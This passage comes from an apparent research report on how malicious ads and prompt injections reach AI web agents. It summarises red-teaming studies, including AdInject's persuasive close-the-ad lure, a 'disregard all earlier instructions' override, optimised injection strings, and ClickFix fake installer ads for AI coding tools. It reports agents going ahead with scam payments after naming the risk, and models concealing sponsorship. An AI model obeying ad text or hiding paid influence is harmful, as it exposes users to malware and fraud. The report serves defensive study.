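The case is also quite different from an injection in an ad slot. The hidden text was on the advertiser's own page, where the attacker controls all the code. An attacker couldn't hide it in a 90-character headline that Google displays as typed. The text was also aimed at the ad network's reviewer, so a shopping agent that opened the page would have found instructions meant for a different system.

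When an AI reviews ads, an attacker who wants to reach agents through them needs wording that the reviewer's model will pass as harmless but that will still steer the agent's model. This is difficult because the two models may be similar. An injection that manipulates both would get around this difficulty, and the glasses page shows that attackers have thought of manipulating the reviewer.

### Whether web crawls can see ads

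Surveys of the public web have found thousands of injections but don't mention ads, and that omission doesn't show that ads are safe. For one such survey, *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Google first looked for known injection phrases, then had Gemini judge whether each suspicious passage belonged to the page around it, and then had people check the results.

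Most of the injections it found were mild. Some were pranks that changed an assistant's tone, and others were meant to influence summaries, promote a business, or keep AI systems away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments and seemed unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the counts, so the growth could be from a very small base.

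Khodayari and colleagues provide the missing counts for an earlier snapshot. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025 and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts. That is about eight pages per million, or one host in 87,000. They also sorted the injections by who had placed them:

| Who placed the text | Share of injections found in Common Crawl |
|---|---|
| The site's operator | 80.6% |
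| Outside contributors whose content the platform hosts, such as job posters | 17.6% |
| Users, for example in comments | 1.8% |

Advertisers are not listed as a category. Injections were also less common on the 10,000 most popular domains, which include sites where advertisers would pay to appear.

But neither survey provides much evidence about ads, because of how Common Crawl gathers pages. Browsers normally fetch display ads separately, so the ads aren't in the page's own HTML. Common Crawl stores the server's responses to its crawler and the plain text it extracts from the HTML. Siteline's *Common Crawl*, an entry in a third-party directory, says the crawler doesn't run JavaScript. If that is right, the archive usually holds the code that requests an ad but not the ad itself. This fits the study of training-data poisoning mentioned earlier, in which ads did not survive scraping.

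Even a crawler that ran the code would see only the ad that won the auction for that visit, which depends partly on the crawler's location and device. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the archive is a sample that generally includes only a random part of each site. Publishers can also block the crawler completely. Google says the archive also misses most social media, where ads are common.

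Khodayari and colleagues opened pages in a real browser and waited 30 seconds for each to finish loading, but only to check whether known injections were visible. They chose pages where the crawl had already found an injection, so an ordinary news page with a malicious ad would not have been included. Their search also covered only text, so it would have missed an injection in a banner image.

Monthly crawls are also far better suited to finding injections that site operators leave in place than those in ads, which change often. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected pages and found that about two-thirds of those available from a year earlier already contained an injection. The malicious ad on the Times site, by contrast, caused harm over a weekend.

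The surveys' results would therefore be much the same whether injections in ad slots were common or non-existent, so they are little evidence either way. The surveys could more easily detect an injection on a landing page, or in a sponsored article that the publisher stores in its own HTML.

### Ads that no network reviews

To see ads as agents receive them, researchers have to make live requests, vary them and save the responses. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) did this for ads outside web pages, in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard agents use to call external tools such as a shop's product search. Some tools return paid items among their results, and the agent's software puts these items directly into the model's input.

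The researchers sent four queries to each of 171 tools that return ads, in five rounds 15 minutes apart. They scored the overlap between two sets of ads from 0 to 1. Repeating a query gave almost the same ads, with an overlap of 0.938. Changing the topic lowered the overlap by 0.42, and changing only the intent (for example, from a general question to a purchase) lowered it by 0.40. A test with one query would therefore have missed many of the ads. Display ads may vary even more, since every page load can bring a new auction.

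These ads are still rare. Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of advertising on 579 of 101,363 open MCP endpoints (0.57%), and 226 servers returned ads in response to their queries. The researchers identified 173 ad networks that target agents, but found references to them in the descriptions of only 10 servers. Tool operators inserted at least 54% of the ads themselves, mostly as links that earn them a commission. The researchers couldn't establish who inserted another 42%.

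An operator who inserts its own ads doesn't need an ad network's approval, so the checks described above, from advertiser verification to user complaints, may not exist. Labels are also unreliable, since only 9.3% of the ads were explicitly marked as sponsored. And 64.9% of the links concealed their destination, so an agent would have to open them to find out where they led.

The study measured disclosure and did not look for injections, so it doesn't show that anyone has attacked agents this way. Placing an ad in most of these tools is also harder than placing one on Google's display network, because an attacker would have to make a deal with each operator or run a tool that agents choose to call. But an attacker who managed it would avoid central review, and their text would go straight to the model, whereas a banner on a news page may never reach it.

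## Trace whether the ad reaches the model

Suppose a malicious 300 × 250 display ad has passed review, and an exchange has placed it in a cross-origin frame beside a news article. An agent's software could fetch the page's HTML without running JavaScript, extract only the article's text, read the accessibility tree from a full browser, or take a screenshot. The first two methods almost always miss the ad. The other two can include it, though several things between the auction and the model may still keep it out.

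### Plain fetches and extracted articles

A plain fetch doesn't run the script that would request the ad, so the model receives at most a few lines of ad code. Common Crawl probably misses ads for the same reason.

A sponsored article in the newspaper's own HTML does reach the model, and the model may have only a label such as "Sponsored" to distinguish it from the reporting.

Programs that extract article text start from a page's HTML and try to keep only the story. They generally look for long runs of prose and discard menus, sidebars and boxes full of links, where most display ads sit. Some work on a page that a full browser has already loaded, so the ad may be on the screen. Even then, the text of an ad in a frame belongs to a separate document, and a program that processes only the main page's document won't find it.

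Paid text is most likely to remain after extraction when it looks like journalism. Extraction could keep the whole of a sponsored article, or of a native ad that the publisher's code inserts between two paragraphs without a frame. The model would then have difficulty recognising the text as an ad, because extraction removes its position, its border and quite possibly its label.

Exchange ads pose little risk to an agent that only summarises articles in this way. Its operator should still check what the software does when a plain fetch fails, because falling back to a full browser would load the ads.

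### Whether networks serve ads to automated browsers

A full browser runs the page's scripts and requests the ad. But the ad industry has a reason to turn agents away, because advertisers don't want to pay for ads shown to software, which the industry calls invalid traffic. *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, a report by Adalytics, a firm that analyses ad delivery for advertisers, quotes the standard definitions. The Media Rating Council, an industry accreditation body, counts bots, known data-centre traffic and custom automation software as invalid. Its data-centre category excludes legitimate browsing from virtual machines, however, and a cloud browser that shops for a real customer could arguably fall under that exception.

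These definitions determine which ad showings an advertiser should count, but invalid showings still happen. Adalytics examined crawls of more than two million websites by three kinds of harmless bot. It found that bots in data centres had received ads from thousands of brands since at least 2020, even though some identified themselves as bots. The sites included the Wall Street Journal, Reuters and the Washington Post. Google's publisher ad server handled millions of these showings, including some to declared bots in Google's own data centres.

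For *Analyzing the (In)Accessibility of Online Advertisements* (2024), Yeung, Kohno and Roesner used an automated browser to visit 90 popular news, shopping, travel and other sites over about a month. Each visit started with a clean profile and no cookies, but the browser still collected 17,221 ads, or about 190 per site.

Neither source shows how often networks refuse to serve ads, because Yeung and colleagues chose sites where they had already seen ads, and Adalytics mostly studied ads that did arrive. Adalytics did find some publishers that consistently withheld ads from one declared bot.

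Filters seem much weaker against bots that don't declare themselves. Integral Ad Science, a company that sells bot detection, labelled declared bots as human 17% of the time in Adalytics' sample and undeclared bots 77% of the time. A web agent that identifies itself as ordinary Chrome would be closer to the undeclared bots. Adalytics also saw ads reach bots that Integral Ad Science's tool had correctly identified.

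Filtering can also come too late to protect an agent. DoubleVerify, another detection company, told the trade publication AdExchanger that it removes such impressions from the counts used to bill advertisers. By then the agent has already read the ad. A source on the buying side doubted that the billing correction is accurate. If it is, the attacker gets the impression free, so a control meant to protect honest advertisers would make attacks on agents slightly cheaper.

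### The user's browser and the data centre

An agent that runs in its user's own browser shares the user's home connection, cookies and browsing history, so it should receive roughly the same ads as the user would, unless an ad blocker removes them. Prompt injection could also do the most damage through this kind of agent, because the agent can act on every site where the user is logged in.

An agent in a data centre usually starts without cookies or history and connects from an address that the ad industry could recognise, which should make it easier to filter. But several sources told AdExchanger that detection companies had missed bots whose addresses industry bodies had already flagged. Outdated address tables may be the cause, and could also explain why some ads meant for people in one country went to bots in another. An attacker who targets ads at a city or country could therefore miss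 cloud agents there or reach agents elsewhere.

Nor does an empty profile guarantee generic ads. Adalytics found personalised ads going to bots that had no cookies or browsing history.

### Position on the page and late loading

Many publishers use lazy loading, in which the page requests an ad only when its slot is about to scroll into view. An agent that finds what it needs on the first screen never loads the ads further down. A banner at the top loads on nearly every visit, so it is a better buy for an attacker, though it probably costs more.

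A screenshot normally covers only the visible part of the page. An accessibility tree can include parts that the agent hasn't scrolled to, but not an ad that hasn't loaded. Software may also shorten the tree to save tokens. In Playwright, a widely used tool that lets language models drive a browser, developers can limit the tree's depth or return only the parts that match a search, according to its *Snapshots* documentation. Lazy loading and shortened trees may help explain why some agents in *Machine-Readable Ads* missed material far down the page.

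Whether the ad reaches the model also depends on when it loads. The documentation for Stagehand, an automation library for AI agents, warns that an element found only intermittently may be in a lazy-loaded frame, and suggests short waits. An agent that reads the page once and answers straight away may finish before the ad appears. A late ad is more likely to be captured if the agent takes many steps, since most of Playwright's tools return a fresh tree after each action.

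The ad in a slot can also change while software is reading it. Yeung and colleagues had their browser scroll up and down each page but still discarded 241 of 8,338 distinct ads because the captures were blank or incomplete. In those cases, a different ad had arrived after the program found the slot but before it saved the contents. An agent whose model takes several seconds to choose an action could similarly read one ad and click on another.

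### What a frame separates

The newspaper's page and the framed ad have different origins. An origin is roughly the address of the site that supplied a document. Under the browser's same-origin policy, code from one origin can't read content from another. This rule limits the framed ad's code, and it also stops the newspaper's scripts from reading the ad. *Controlled Frame* (Renzulli and Hangl), part of Google's documentation for Chrome developers, describes this isolation as working in both directions.

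But the policy restricts code that runs inside pages, and an agent's software controls the browser from outside, often through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, a debugging interface that can open a session with each frame. The software can collect the text of the article and the ad and put both into one observation without breaking any rule the browser enforces.

Whether an ad in a frame reaches the model depends on the tool. In Playwright's tree, references for elements in the first frame begin with "f1", so the frame's contents are available to the model. According to a guide by Hyperping, a monitoring company, Playwright can also click and type inside a frame from another domain, which a script in the surrounding page can't do.

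According to Browserbase's *Taming iframes*, Stagehand used to read only the page's main document but now reads every frame, including those the browser runs in a separate process, and combines their accessibility trees into one. Stagehand's version 2 documentation describes frame support as an option and advises developers to use it only when necessary, because it can slow the agent down. One agent built on Stagehand could therefore see an ad that another misses.

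Other tools have had similar gaps. Nous Research's *Browser CDP Supervisor* says that its Hermes agent could see that a cross-origin frame existed but couldn't click or type inside it without a separate debugging session, which the supervisor now provides. Octomind, which makes an AI agent for testing websites, warns that its agent may not process such frames correctly by default. Its workaround is a setting that starts the browser with web security disabled. On pages with ads, that setting could also remove the rule that keeps an ad's code out of the article.

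Developers treat these gaps as faults to fix, because frames also hold payment forms and other content agents need. So an agent that misses framed ads today may start to see them after a routine update. However, some vendors now withhold certain frames on purpose.

Trail of Bits treats each website as a separate trust zone and argues that agentic browsers have lost much of the isolation between them. An agent that obeys an ad's text might open the user's email in another tab, which the ad's own code can't do. None of the firm's demonstrations used a framed ad, so applying its argument to ads requires a small inference.

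The firm proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The software would list every origin whose content has entered the chat and block all outgoing requests once the list held more than one. This rule is hard to apply to ads in frames. Counting each frame as an origin would stop the agent immediately on almost any newspaper page with an exchange ad, while counting only the page would make the software treat the ad's words as the newspaper's.

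### What survives in the tree and the screenshot

Once the software reads the frame, how much of the ad's text it gets depends on the format the advertiser chose. The accessibility tree contains all the text of an HTML5 or AMPHTML ad, but at most a short label for an uploaded image. Yeung and colleagues found that many ad images had no alternative text, the description a screen reader reads aloud.

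Two ads can look identical on the screen but differ in the accessibility tree. For example, one inserts a clickable picture as an image with a description, while the other uses the same picture as a background without one. Browsers can also take an element's name from a label that only assistive software reads, so an advertiser who controls the ad's code can put words in the tree that no person sees on the page. Anyone investigating an incident should save the tree as well as the screenshot.

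A screenshot shows any visible ad, however the advertiser built it, but the ad's text must be legible at the size the model receives. *LoginTrap* groups ads with pop-ups and banners as visual attacks. That category is too narrow for ads that contain real text, which a model can also read through the accessibility tree. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, only the accessibility tree, it still clicked their ad in 73% of trials.

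Many agents receive both forms, and the two reinforce each other. Zhang and colleagues tested agents that saw a tree and a numbered screenshot. Emptying the pop-up's label in the tree while keeping its picture reduced the share of steps on which the agent clicked from 92% to 68% in one test environment and from 62% to 43% in another.

A model can read an ad more easily than it can tell the ad from the article. Playwright's "f1" prefix shows that an element is in a frame, but videos and comment boxes use frames too, and the prefix doesn't name the site that supplied the content. The software could identify that site, because a script can list the address of every frame on a page, according to Playwright's *Frame*. Labels such as "sponsored" or "promoted" help only if they are in the tree. Yeung and colleagues cite news reports that Facebook's code left ads unlabelled for blind users for two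 years, and a model reading the same tree would not have seen a label either.

A screenshot has more clues, such as a border, the slot's position and a small "Ad" notice. But an agent may click despite the notice. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the "OK" on their pop-up with "ADVERTISEMENT", an agent using only screenshots still clicked it in 67% of steps, down from 93%.

### How test set-ups insert their ads

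Wang and colleagues' ad server connects to the test browser through the Chrome DevTools Protocol and has it run a script whenever a new page opens. The script builds the ad and adds it to the page's own document, so the ad shows up in both the tree and the screenshot. The ad also skips the auction, the bot filters, lazy loading and the frame.

Because AdInject's ad has no frame, an agent whose software reads only the main document would see it but miss the same ad served in a frame by an exchange, so the test would overstate the agent's exposure. For an agent that merges all frames into one tree, the missing frame probably makes little difference. AdInject's method also resembles how a publisher loads an ad directly into the page.

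Zhang and colleagues change the model's observation without changing the page. Their program draws the pop-up onto the screenshot at up to 960 × 540 pixels, about seven times the area of a 300 × 250 ad, and adds a matching entry to the accessibility tree, normally as a button. The pop-up never exists in the browser, and the software ignores any click on it. This fairly tests how a model reacts to a given input, but it can't show whether a real page would have produced that input.

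Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, intervene later still. They insert a string of characters into the finished prompt, at a point in the page's text that an attacker might control. They optimised these strings against a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. One string makes the agent click a banner ad on a tour company's website. They present this as what could happen if an attacker put such a string in an ad that ran on many sites. But the string makes the agent click element 551, the number the software had given that banner. The same ad would usually have a different number on another page, and the ad's buyer couldn't know that number in advance.

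None of these set-ups reproduces an ad that an exchange delivers inside a frame. Yeung and colleagues come closest, since their browser received real ads and saved the accessibility trees of ads nested several frames deep. But they studied ordinary ads, and no model had to act on them.

The table compares the four reading methods for the framed ad in the example.

| Reading method | Does the ad load? | Does its text survive? | Can the model tell it from the publisher's text? | How the studies inserted an ad |
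|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fetch without JavaScript | No | No, only the code that requests the ad | The question doesn't arise | No test |
| Article-text extraction | Only if a full browser loads the page first | Rarely | Hardly, once layout and labels are gone | No test |
| Accessibility tree | Often, if the slot comes near the visible area | Yes, if it is real text and the software reads frames; an image leaves a label at most | Sometimes, from a label or frame reference | Wang and colleagues: in the page's document. Zhang and colleagues: as an extra entry. Johnson and colleagues: in the finished prompt |
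| Screenshot | Often, if the slot comes near the visible area | Yes, if visible and legible | Often, from a label, border or position | Wang and colleagues: in the page's document. Zhang and colleagues: drawn onto the picture |

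## Assess sponsored search results and ads in AI answers

A sponsored search result avoids most of the obstacles that keep a model from reading a framed display ad, because it is ordinary text in the search engine's own page. It usually appears above the unpaid results, so an agent that opens the page will probably read it at the first step. Its very short length limits some attacks much more than others.

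### Instructions in the entry, or a trap behind it

An attacker can put instructions for the agent in the sponsored entry itself, or buy an ordinary-looking entry that leads to a harmful landing page.

Google's 30- and 90-character ad fields are a serious obstacle to written instructions, which have to get the model's attention, give it a reason to act and name an action. A decoy ad is easier to fit because it only has to get a click. "Download Claude Code" takes up 20 of a headline's 30 characters, and an ad reviewer would have no reason to object to the wording because an honest advertiser could have written it. Once the agent opens the landing page, the attacker can use unlimited text, working code and, if it helps, a full injection.

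Instructions in the entry do have the advantage of not needing a click. A short line like the hotel slogan described earlier might sway an agent that answers from the results page alone, but 90 characters are unlikely to get it to hand over a password. All the malicious search ads described below were decoys aimed at people.

### Search ads that imitate AI tools

The decoy is an old method. The FBI's *Cyber Criminals Impersonating Brands Using Search Engine Advertisement Services to Defraud Users* (2022) warned of ads that used domains similar to those of real businesses. The ads looked almost the same as actual search results and led to copies of the businesses' websites that hosted ransomware or stole logins. The FBI's *Cyber Criminals Impersonating Employee Self-Service Websites to Steal Victim Information and Funds* (2025) described the same trick with fake versions of the sites where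 employees manage their pay.

Attackers have since turned to AI tools. Gadget's *Claude AI popularity inspires hackers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the security firm Kaspersky found Google ads that led to a fake ChatGPT tutorial for installing Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Following the instructions installed a program that steals data from Macs.

By March 2026, attackers were imitating the installation page for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Help Net Security's *Fake Claude Code install pages highlight rise of “InstallFix” attacks* (2026) reports that they copied the page and changed only the installation commands. Every link led to the real Anthropic site. Bitdefender's *Windows and macOS Malware Spreads via Fake “Claude Code” Google Ads* describes a similar page that gave Windows and Mac users different commands.

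Later campaigns used different brands and delivery routes. Apostol's *Google Ads and Claude.ai Shared Chats Abused to Distribute Mac Malware* describes ads that led to malicious instructions in a shared Claude conversation. In *When Trust Becomes the Payload in a Fake Codex ClickFix Campaign*, Osmani and Waizel (2026) analysed ads for a fake version of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In November, ThreatRoundup reported in *Fake Claude Code and Homebrew Ads Hand Mac Developers a Malware Command* (2026) that one of these ads had appeared under the name of a nutrition company.

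*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a top sponsored listing on Google that led to a fake online shop for the supermarket chain ALDI. The shop offered a television on wheels, which ALDI didn't sell, according to Google's AI overview.

| Search query | Where the ad led | Harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "install Claude Code" | A copied installation page on a lookalike domain | Amatera, a program that steals data from Windows computers | Help Net Security |
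| "download claude code" | Fake documentation on a Squarespace subdomain | A data stealer on Windows; remote control of Macs | Bitdefender |
| "Claude mac download" | A shared chat on claude.ai | Theft of browser logins, cookies and saved Mac passwords | Apostol |
| "codex macos download" | A fake download page on Google Sites | Probably Atomic macOS Stealer, which takes logins and cryptocurrency data | Osmani and Waizel |
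| "claude code mac download" | A fake installer page | Mac malware, in part linked to Atomic macOS Stealer | ThreatRoundup |
| "rolling tv on wheels" | A fake ALDI shop | Payment to a fraudulent store | Wu and colleagues |

Most of the fake installers used ClickFix, a technique in which a page persuades visitors to paste a command into their computer's terminal. An agent confined to a browser can't run the command, but it could give the command to its user as the official way to install the program. A coding agent with terminal access could run it directly.

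The attackers also seem to have got around the advertiser checks that make it hard to replace an account. Bitdefender believes they took over a real Malaysian company's advertiser account, which Google has since deactivated. The November ads are also consistent with a takeover, and one ad for Codex still contained text about health products. A stolen account comes with a good record and perhaps enough past spending to qualify for HTML5 ads.

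Checking the domain offers less protection than it seems to. In the case Apostol describes, the ad gave claude.ai as its destination, and the malicious chat was on that site. An agent restricted to Anthropic's domains could have opened it.

Some of the pages showed different content to different visitors. When Osmani and Waizel opened the fake Codex page on a device that wasn't a Mac, they received harmless content. An agent running on Linux in a data centre would probably have received the same content, while an agent on its user's Mac could have received the malware command. SC Media's *Hackers use Bing redirects in Google ads for fake Claude installers* describes another campaign, in which the ad's link went first to Bing and then to a retailer's hacked website, which forwarded visitors to the fake page. The attackers checked where each visitor had come from and the headers their browser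 sent, which helped to hide the malware from security scanners.

### What agents do on a fraudulent landing page

Wu and colleagues tested how often web agents are deceived once they reach a scam website. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites on their own servers and gave agents ordinary tasks to complete there, such as booking a rental. They counted an agent as deceived if it took the final step, for example by confirming a payment. The share of tasks in which agents were deceived ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash in between.

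The agents went ahead with 28% of the scams that involved a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The rate was 8% for fake virus warnings and malicious downloads, which are the closest match to the fake installers. None of the agents had a terminal, so that rate doesn't measure how often a coding agent would run a ClickFix command.

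When the researchers asked the same models directly whether each site was a scam, the models identified 97% of the scams. Adding a sentence to the user's request warning that some websites may be scams reduced deception by 24 percentage points in the three models tested. But inattention can't be the whole explanation, because in 45% of the episodes in which an agent was deceived, it had named a specific risk and then gone ahead. These agents often gave the user's request as their reason, as if a request to book a flat also authorised a strange deposit to a private individual.

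Real scams may be harder to spot than these, because a fraudulent shop may show no warning sign until the goods fail to arrive. Wu and colleagues made sure that every site showed a warning sign before the final step, and had to add one to about half of them.

The agents also started on the scam site, so these results don't show how often an agent would see a decoy ad and open it.

### Which agents see paid entries

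Many agents get search results from a search API, a service that returns results as data, instead of opening a results page. Their software sends the query to the API and passes the titles, addresses and extracts to the model. If the API returns only unpaid results, an attacker can't reach the model by buying a search ad. The operator can check this by sending the API a few queries that advertisers would pay for, such as "buy walking boots", and looking for paid items in the raw responses.

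Unpaid results can also lead to malicious pages. SC Media's *‘Claude Code install’ search result leads to ClickFix infostealer attack* describes a fake installation page that attackers pushed to the top of the search results by manipulating the ranking. An agent using an ad-free search API could still have found that page.

The agent tools that Pouryousef and colleagues studied return paid items, and these are hard to recognise as ads. The researchers looked for five kinds of disclosure: a sponsored label, the advertiser's name, the reason for showing the ad, the commercial relationship, and separation from other results. They found none of the five in 42.2% of the ads. EasyList, a filter list that many ad blockers use, matched only 4.5% of the ad links.

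An agent that opens Google or Bing in a full browser receives the page much as a person would, including any ads the search engine serves it. This kind of agent is the most exposed to the campaigns in the table, because it types the same queries and sees the same entries as people do.

On a shopping site, sellers pay the retailer to place their products among the search results, often in the same grid as the unpaid listings. A sponsored entry usually opens a product page on the same site, so the seller has to use the retailer's template and can't send the agent to an outside page. That rules out most fake installers, but the agent might still buy a worse or more expensive product.

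### Whether agents choose sponsored entries

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) uses a mock shop to test what influences an agent's choice. Each search returned eight products, based on Amazon listings, in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot and had to buy one product for a typical person. The researchers created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, shuffling the positions and varying the prices and ratings. They also attached a "Sponsored" tag to random products, so they could measure the tag's effect separately from that of product quality.

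They estimated a coefficient β for each feature. If an agent would otherwise choose a product with probability p, and the rest of the page stays the same, the feature changes that probability to

p × e^β ÷ (1 − p + p × e^β)

The table starts with a bottom-row product that an agent would choose 10% of the time. The researchers report the figures for the label. The figures in the other two columns come from applying the same formula to the researchers' estimates for the top row.

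| Model | Sponsored label only | Top row only | Top row with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 27.4% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 24.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% |

All three models chose sponsored products slightly less often, although the effect for Claude Sonnet 4 is barely statistically significant. Their preference for the top row was much stronger. A seller who pays to move a product from the bottom row to the top therefore gains far more from the position than they lose from the label with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, while the two effects roughly cancel out with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This assumes that the label has the same effect in both rows.

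The models still favoured early positions and avoided the label when the researchers gave them a plain data list without images. This suggests that agents using an API with paid results have similar biases. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

Other experiments also suggest that search ads are well placed to influence agents. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026), nearly all the agents clicked an item less often when the researchers moved it from the top of the page to the middle or bottom. *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found that text matching the user's query generally influenced them more than text inside an image. A sponsored result appears near the top of the page, and its advertiser chooses which queries to target and can write text to match them.

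According to Pouryousef and colleagues, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that the small penalty for sponsored entries weakens when the system prompt describes the agent as working for a booking platform.

The shopping figures can't be applied directly to malicious search ads. Allouah and colleagues made the agent buy one of a set of ordinary products, whereas an agent looking for Claude Code may know Anthropic's web address and go straight there. Newer models may also behave differently. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash during the study switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

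### Ads in AI assistants

Companies also sell ads alongside AI assistants' answers. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 11 August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adults on the Free and Go plans may see ads, while Plus, Pro and business accounts have none. Each ad appears below ChatGPT's response and consists of the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a description, an image and a link to a landing page.

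OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that ChatGPT can't see them by default. If so, an attacker can't use an ordinary ChatGPT ad to inject instructions into ChatGPT, because the model can only follow text that enters its input. The ad could still deceive the person who reads it.

OpenAI doesn't say whether its software picks the ad before or after ChatGPT writes the answer. The order matters less than whether the ad's text ever enters the model's context. If an assistant added an ad after its first answer but kept the ad's text in the chat history, the model would read that text before writing its second answer.

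Outsiders can check only part of OpenAI's account. Lurie and colleagues (2026) audited the ads and found that ChatGPT displays them below the response, separate from the generated text, as Pouryousef and colleagues report. But the layout doesn't show what the model receives, so we have to rely on OpenAI for that.

The one documented exception is that a user can open an ad's menu and choose "Ask ChatGPT", which shares the ad with the model so that it can answer questions about it. This puts the advertiser's words in the model's input, so injection becomes possible in principle. OpenAI says that advertisers don't influence ChatGPT's responses about shared ads, but it doesn't explain what would stop a malicious ad from doing so, or say whether the model receives the ad's image and landing page as well as its text. If the chat history setting is on, ChatGPT can refer to the conversation in later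 chats, so an injection might affect those chats too.

The system that selects ads could also be a target. It uses the conversation, the ad's text and landing page, and "context hints" from the advertiser. OpenAI doesn't say whether a language model does the matching. If one does, an attacker might try to get it to match an ad to every conversation, much as the seller of military glasses tried to get an AI reviewer to approve its page.

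OpenAI's separation also protects only ChatGPT's own model. Another company's web agent that used ChatGPT through a browser would see the ad, as it would on any other page.

Other assistants may handle ads differently from ChatGPT. Pouryousef and colleagues list 107 ad networks that reach users only through chat apps and similar software, including Microsoft's ads in Copilot, though some of the networks may have closed. They also describe a proposal by Wu and Bao (2025) in which the assistant would fetch ads through a tool and mark them as ads in the model's input. The model would then read every ad, and the marking would help only if the model treated the marked text as ads and not as instructions. Anyone assessing an assistant with ads should ask its maker whether the advertiser's text ever enters the model's input, including later in the conversation.

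An assistant's operator can also tell the model to promote a sponsor. This isn't prompt injection, because the instruction comes from the company that runs the assistant, but it shows how commercial text can affect a model that treats it as authoritative. A 2026 study by Addison Wu and colleagues found that models with such instructions favour the sponsor's products and can conceal the sponsorship. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiment with twelve models and found that a user request of about thirty tokens defeated the sponsored recommendations. An advertiser's text should carry less authority than an operator's instruction, so it may be even easier to override.

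People seem receptive to this kind of promotion. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants, in which e-books were randomly selected to be sponsored. Participants chose the sponsored books much more often when a chatbot actively recommended them than when they had a traditional search placement. That gives advertisers a reason to want their text inside the answer, where it would also be most useful to an attacker.

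## Examine how agents responded to malicious ads

Whether an agent clicks a malicious ad that has reached the model's input depends mainly on the model and the ad's wording. Agents built on models from 2024 and early 2025 ignored crude ads but usually clicked well-worded ones. In tests from 2026, two leading models almost never engaged with malicious ads, while another recent model did what the attacker wanted in more than a third of trials.

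Most of the evidence comes from four studies, which differ in what they count as success.

| Study | Tests | Models | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 50 tasks on OSWorld, 72 on VisualWebArena | Five, all from 2024 | The agent clicks the pop-up, counted per step |
| Wang and colleagues | 43 tasks on OSWorld, 72 on VisualWebArena | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, UI-TARS | The agent clicks the ad, counted per task |
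| Navot | Single screenshots | Three general models and a small detector | The model locates the wanted button inside the ad |
| *ANGLER* | 100 trials per model on each of nine websites | Eight, from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol | The attacker's goal is still met when the agent stops |

OSWorld tests agents on a working computer desktop, and VisualWebArena tests them on copies of websites, such as a classified ads site. The first two studies used the same 72 VisualWebArena tasks, so their results on those tasks are the easiest to compare.

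### What the percentages count

The pop-up study's main result is that agents clicked the pop-up on an average of 86% of the steps that had one. This attack success rate was 93% on OSWorld and 73% on VisualWebArena.

Counting steps can exaggerate how many tasks the attack affects. Zhang and colleagues ignored each click and redrew the pop-up at the next step if there was room for it. An agent that kept clicking made no progress, but each click added to the total. A single OSWorld task could contribute up to 15 clicks.

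A low step rate can also understate the risk, because one click may be enough to harm the user. In the one test where the agent clicked on 10.4% of steps, in which the prompt also warned the agent, it clicked in 44% of tasks, about four times the step rate. If the steps were independent, an agent with that step rate would click at least once in 81% of 15-step tasks. The measured figure is probably lower because the clicks were concentrated in certain tasks and some tasks ended early.

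Wang and colleagues showed one ad per task, removed it after the agent clicked it, and repeated every experiment three times. Their click rate is therefore the share of tasks in which the agent clicked the ad, which is closer to what a user would care about.

Removing the ad also changed how much the attack disrupted the user's task. In the pop-up study, GPT-4-Turbo, given an accessibility tree and a numbered screenshot, completed 52% of the OSWorld tasks normally and 8% under attack. In AdInject, GPT-4o completed about 45% of the VisualWebArena tasks with or without the ad, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 45% with the ad and 33% without it. The ad is unlikely to have helped Claude, so gaps of this size may be partly noise.

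Neither study followed the agent to a malicious page. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) defends stopping at the click because falling for the lure and misbehaving on the attacker's page are separate failures, and because a click is easy to measure and doesn't depend on how inventive the attacker's next page is. This is a good reason to report clicks separately, but a click is not equivalent to harm. On the rebuilt scam websites described earlier, agents did not take the final step in most tasks.

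### What persuades an agent to click

Wang and colleagues compared five ads on the 72 VisualWebArena tasks. The agents received an accessibility tree and a screenshot.

| Ad | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary ad for coffee | 0% | 0% |
| A command to disregard all earlier instructions | 0% | 0% |
| A fake virus alert | 20.8% | 1.4% |
| A guess at the user's request | 4.2% | 3.2% |
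| AdInject's claim that the ad is in the way and must be closed | 93.5% | 66.7% |

The coffee ad result shows that these agents didn't click ads indiscriminately. *Machine-Readable Ads* reports broadly consistent behavior on a copy of a news site, where agents ignored calls to action that appeared only in an image, and clicked banners only when the banners had a text label or a button that the software could identify.

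The generic override failed completely, although Khodayari and colleagues found this type of injection most often on the web. AdInject's ad instead gives the agent a reason to click that fits its existing task.
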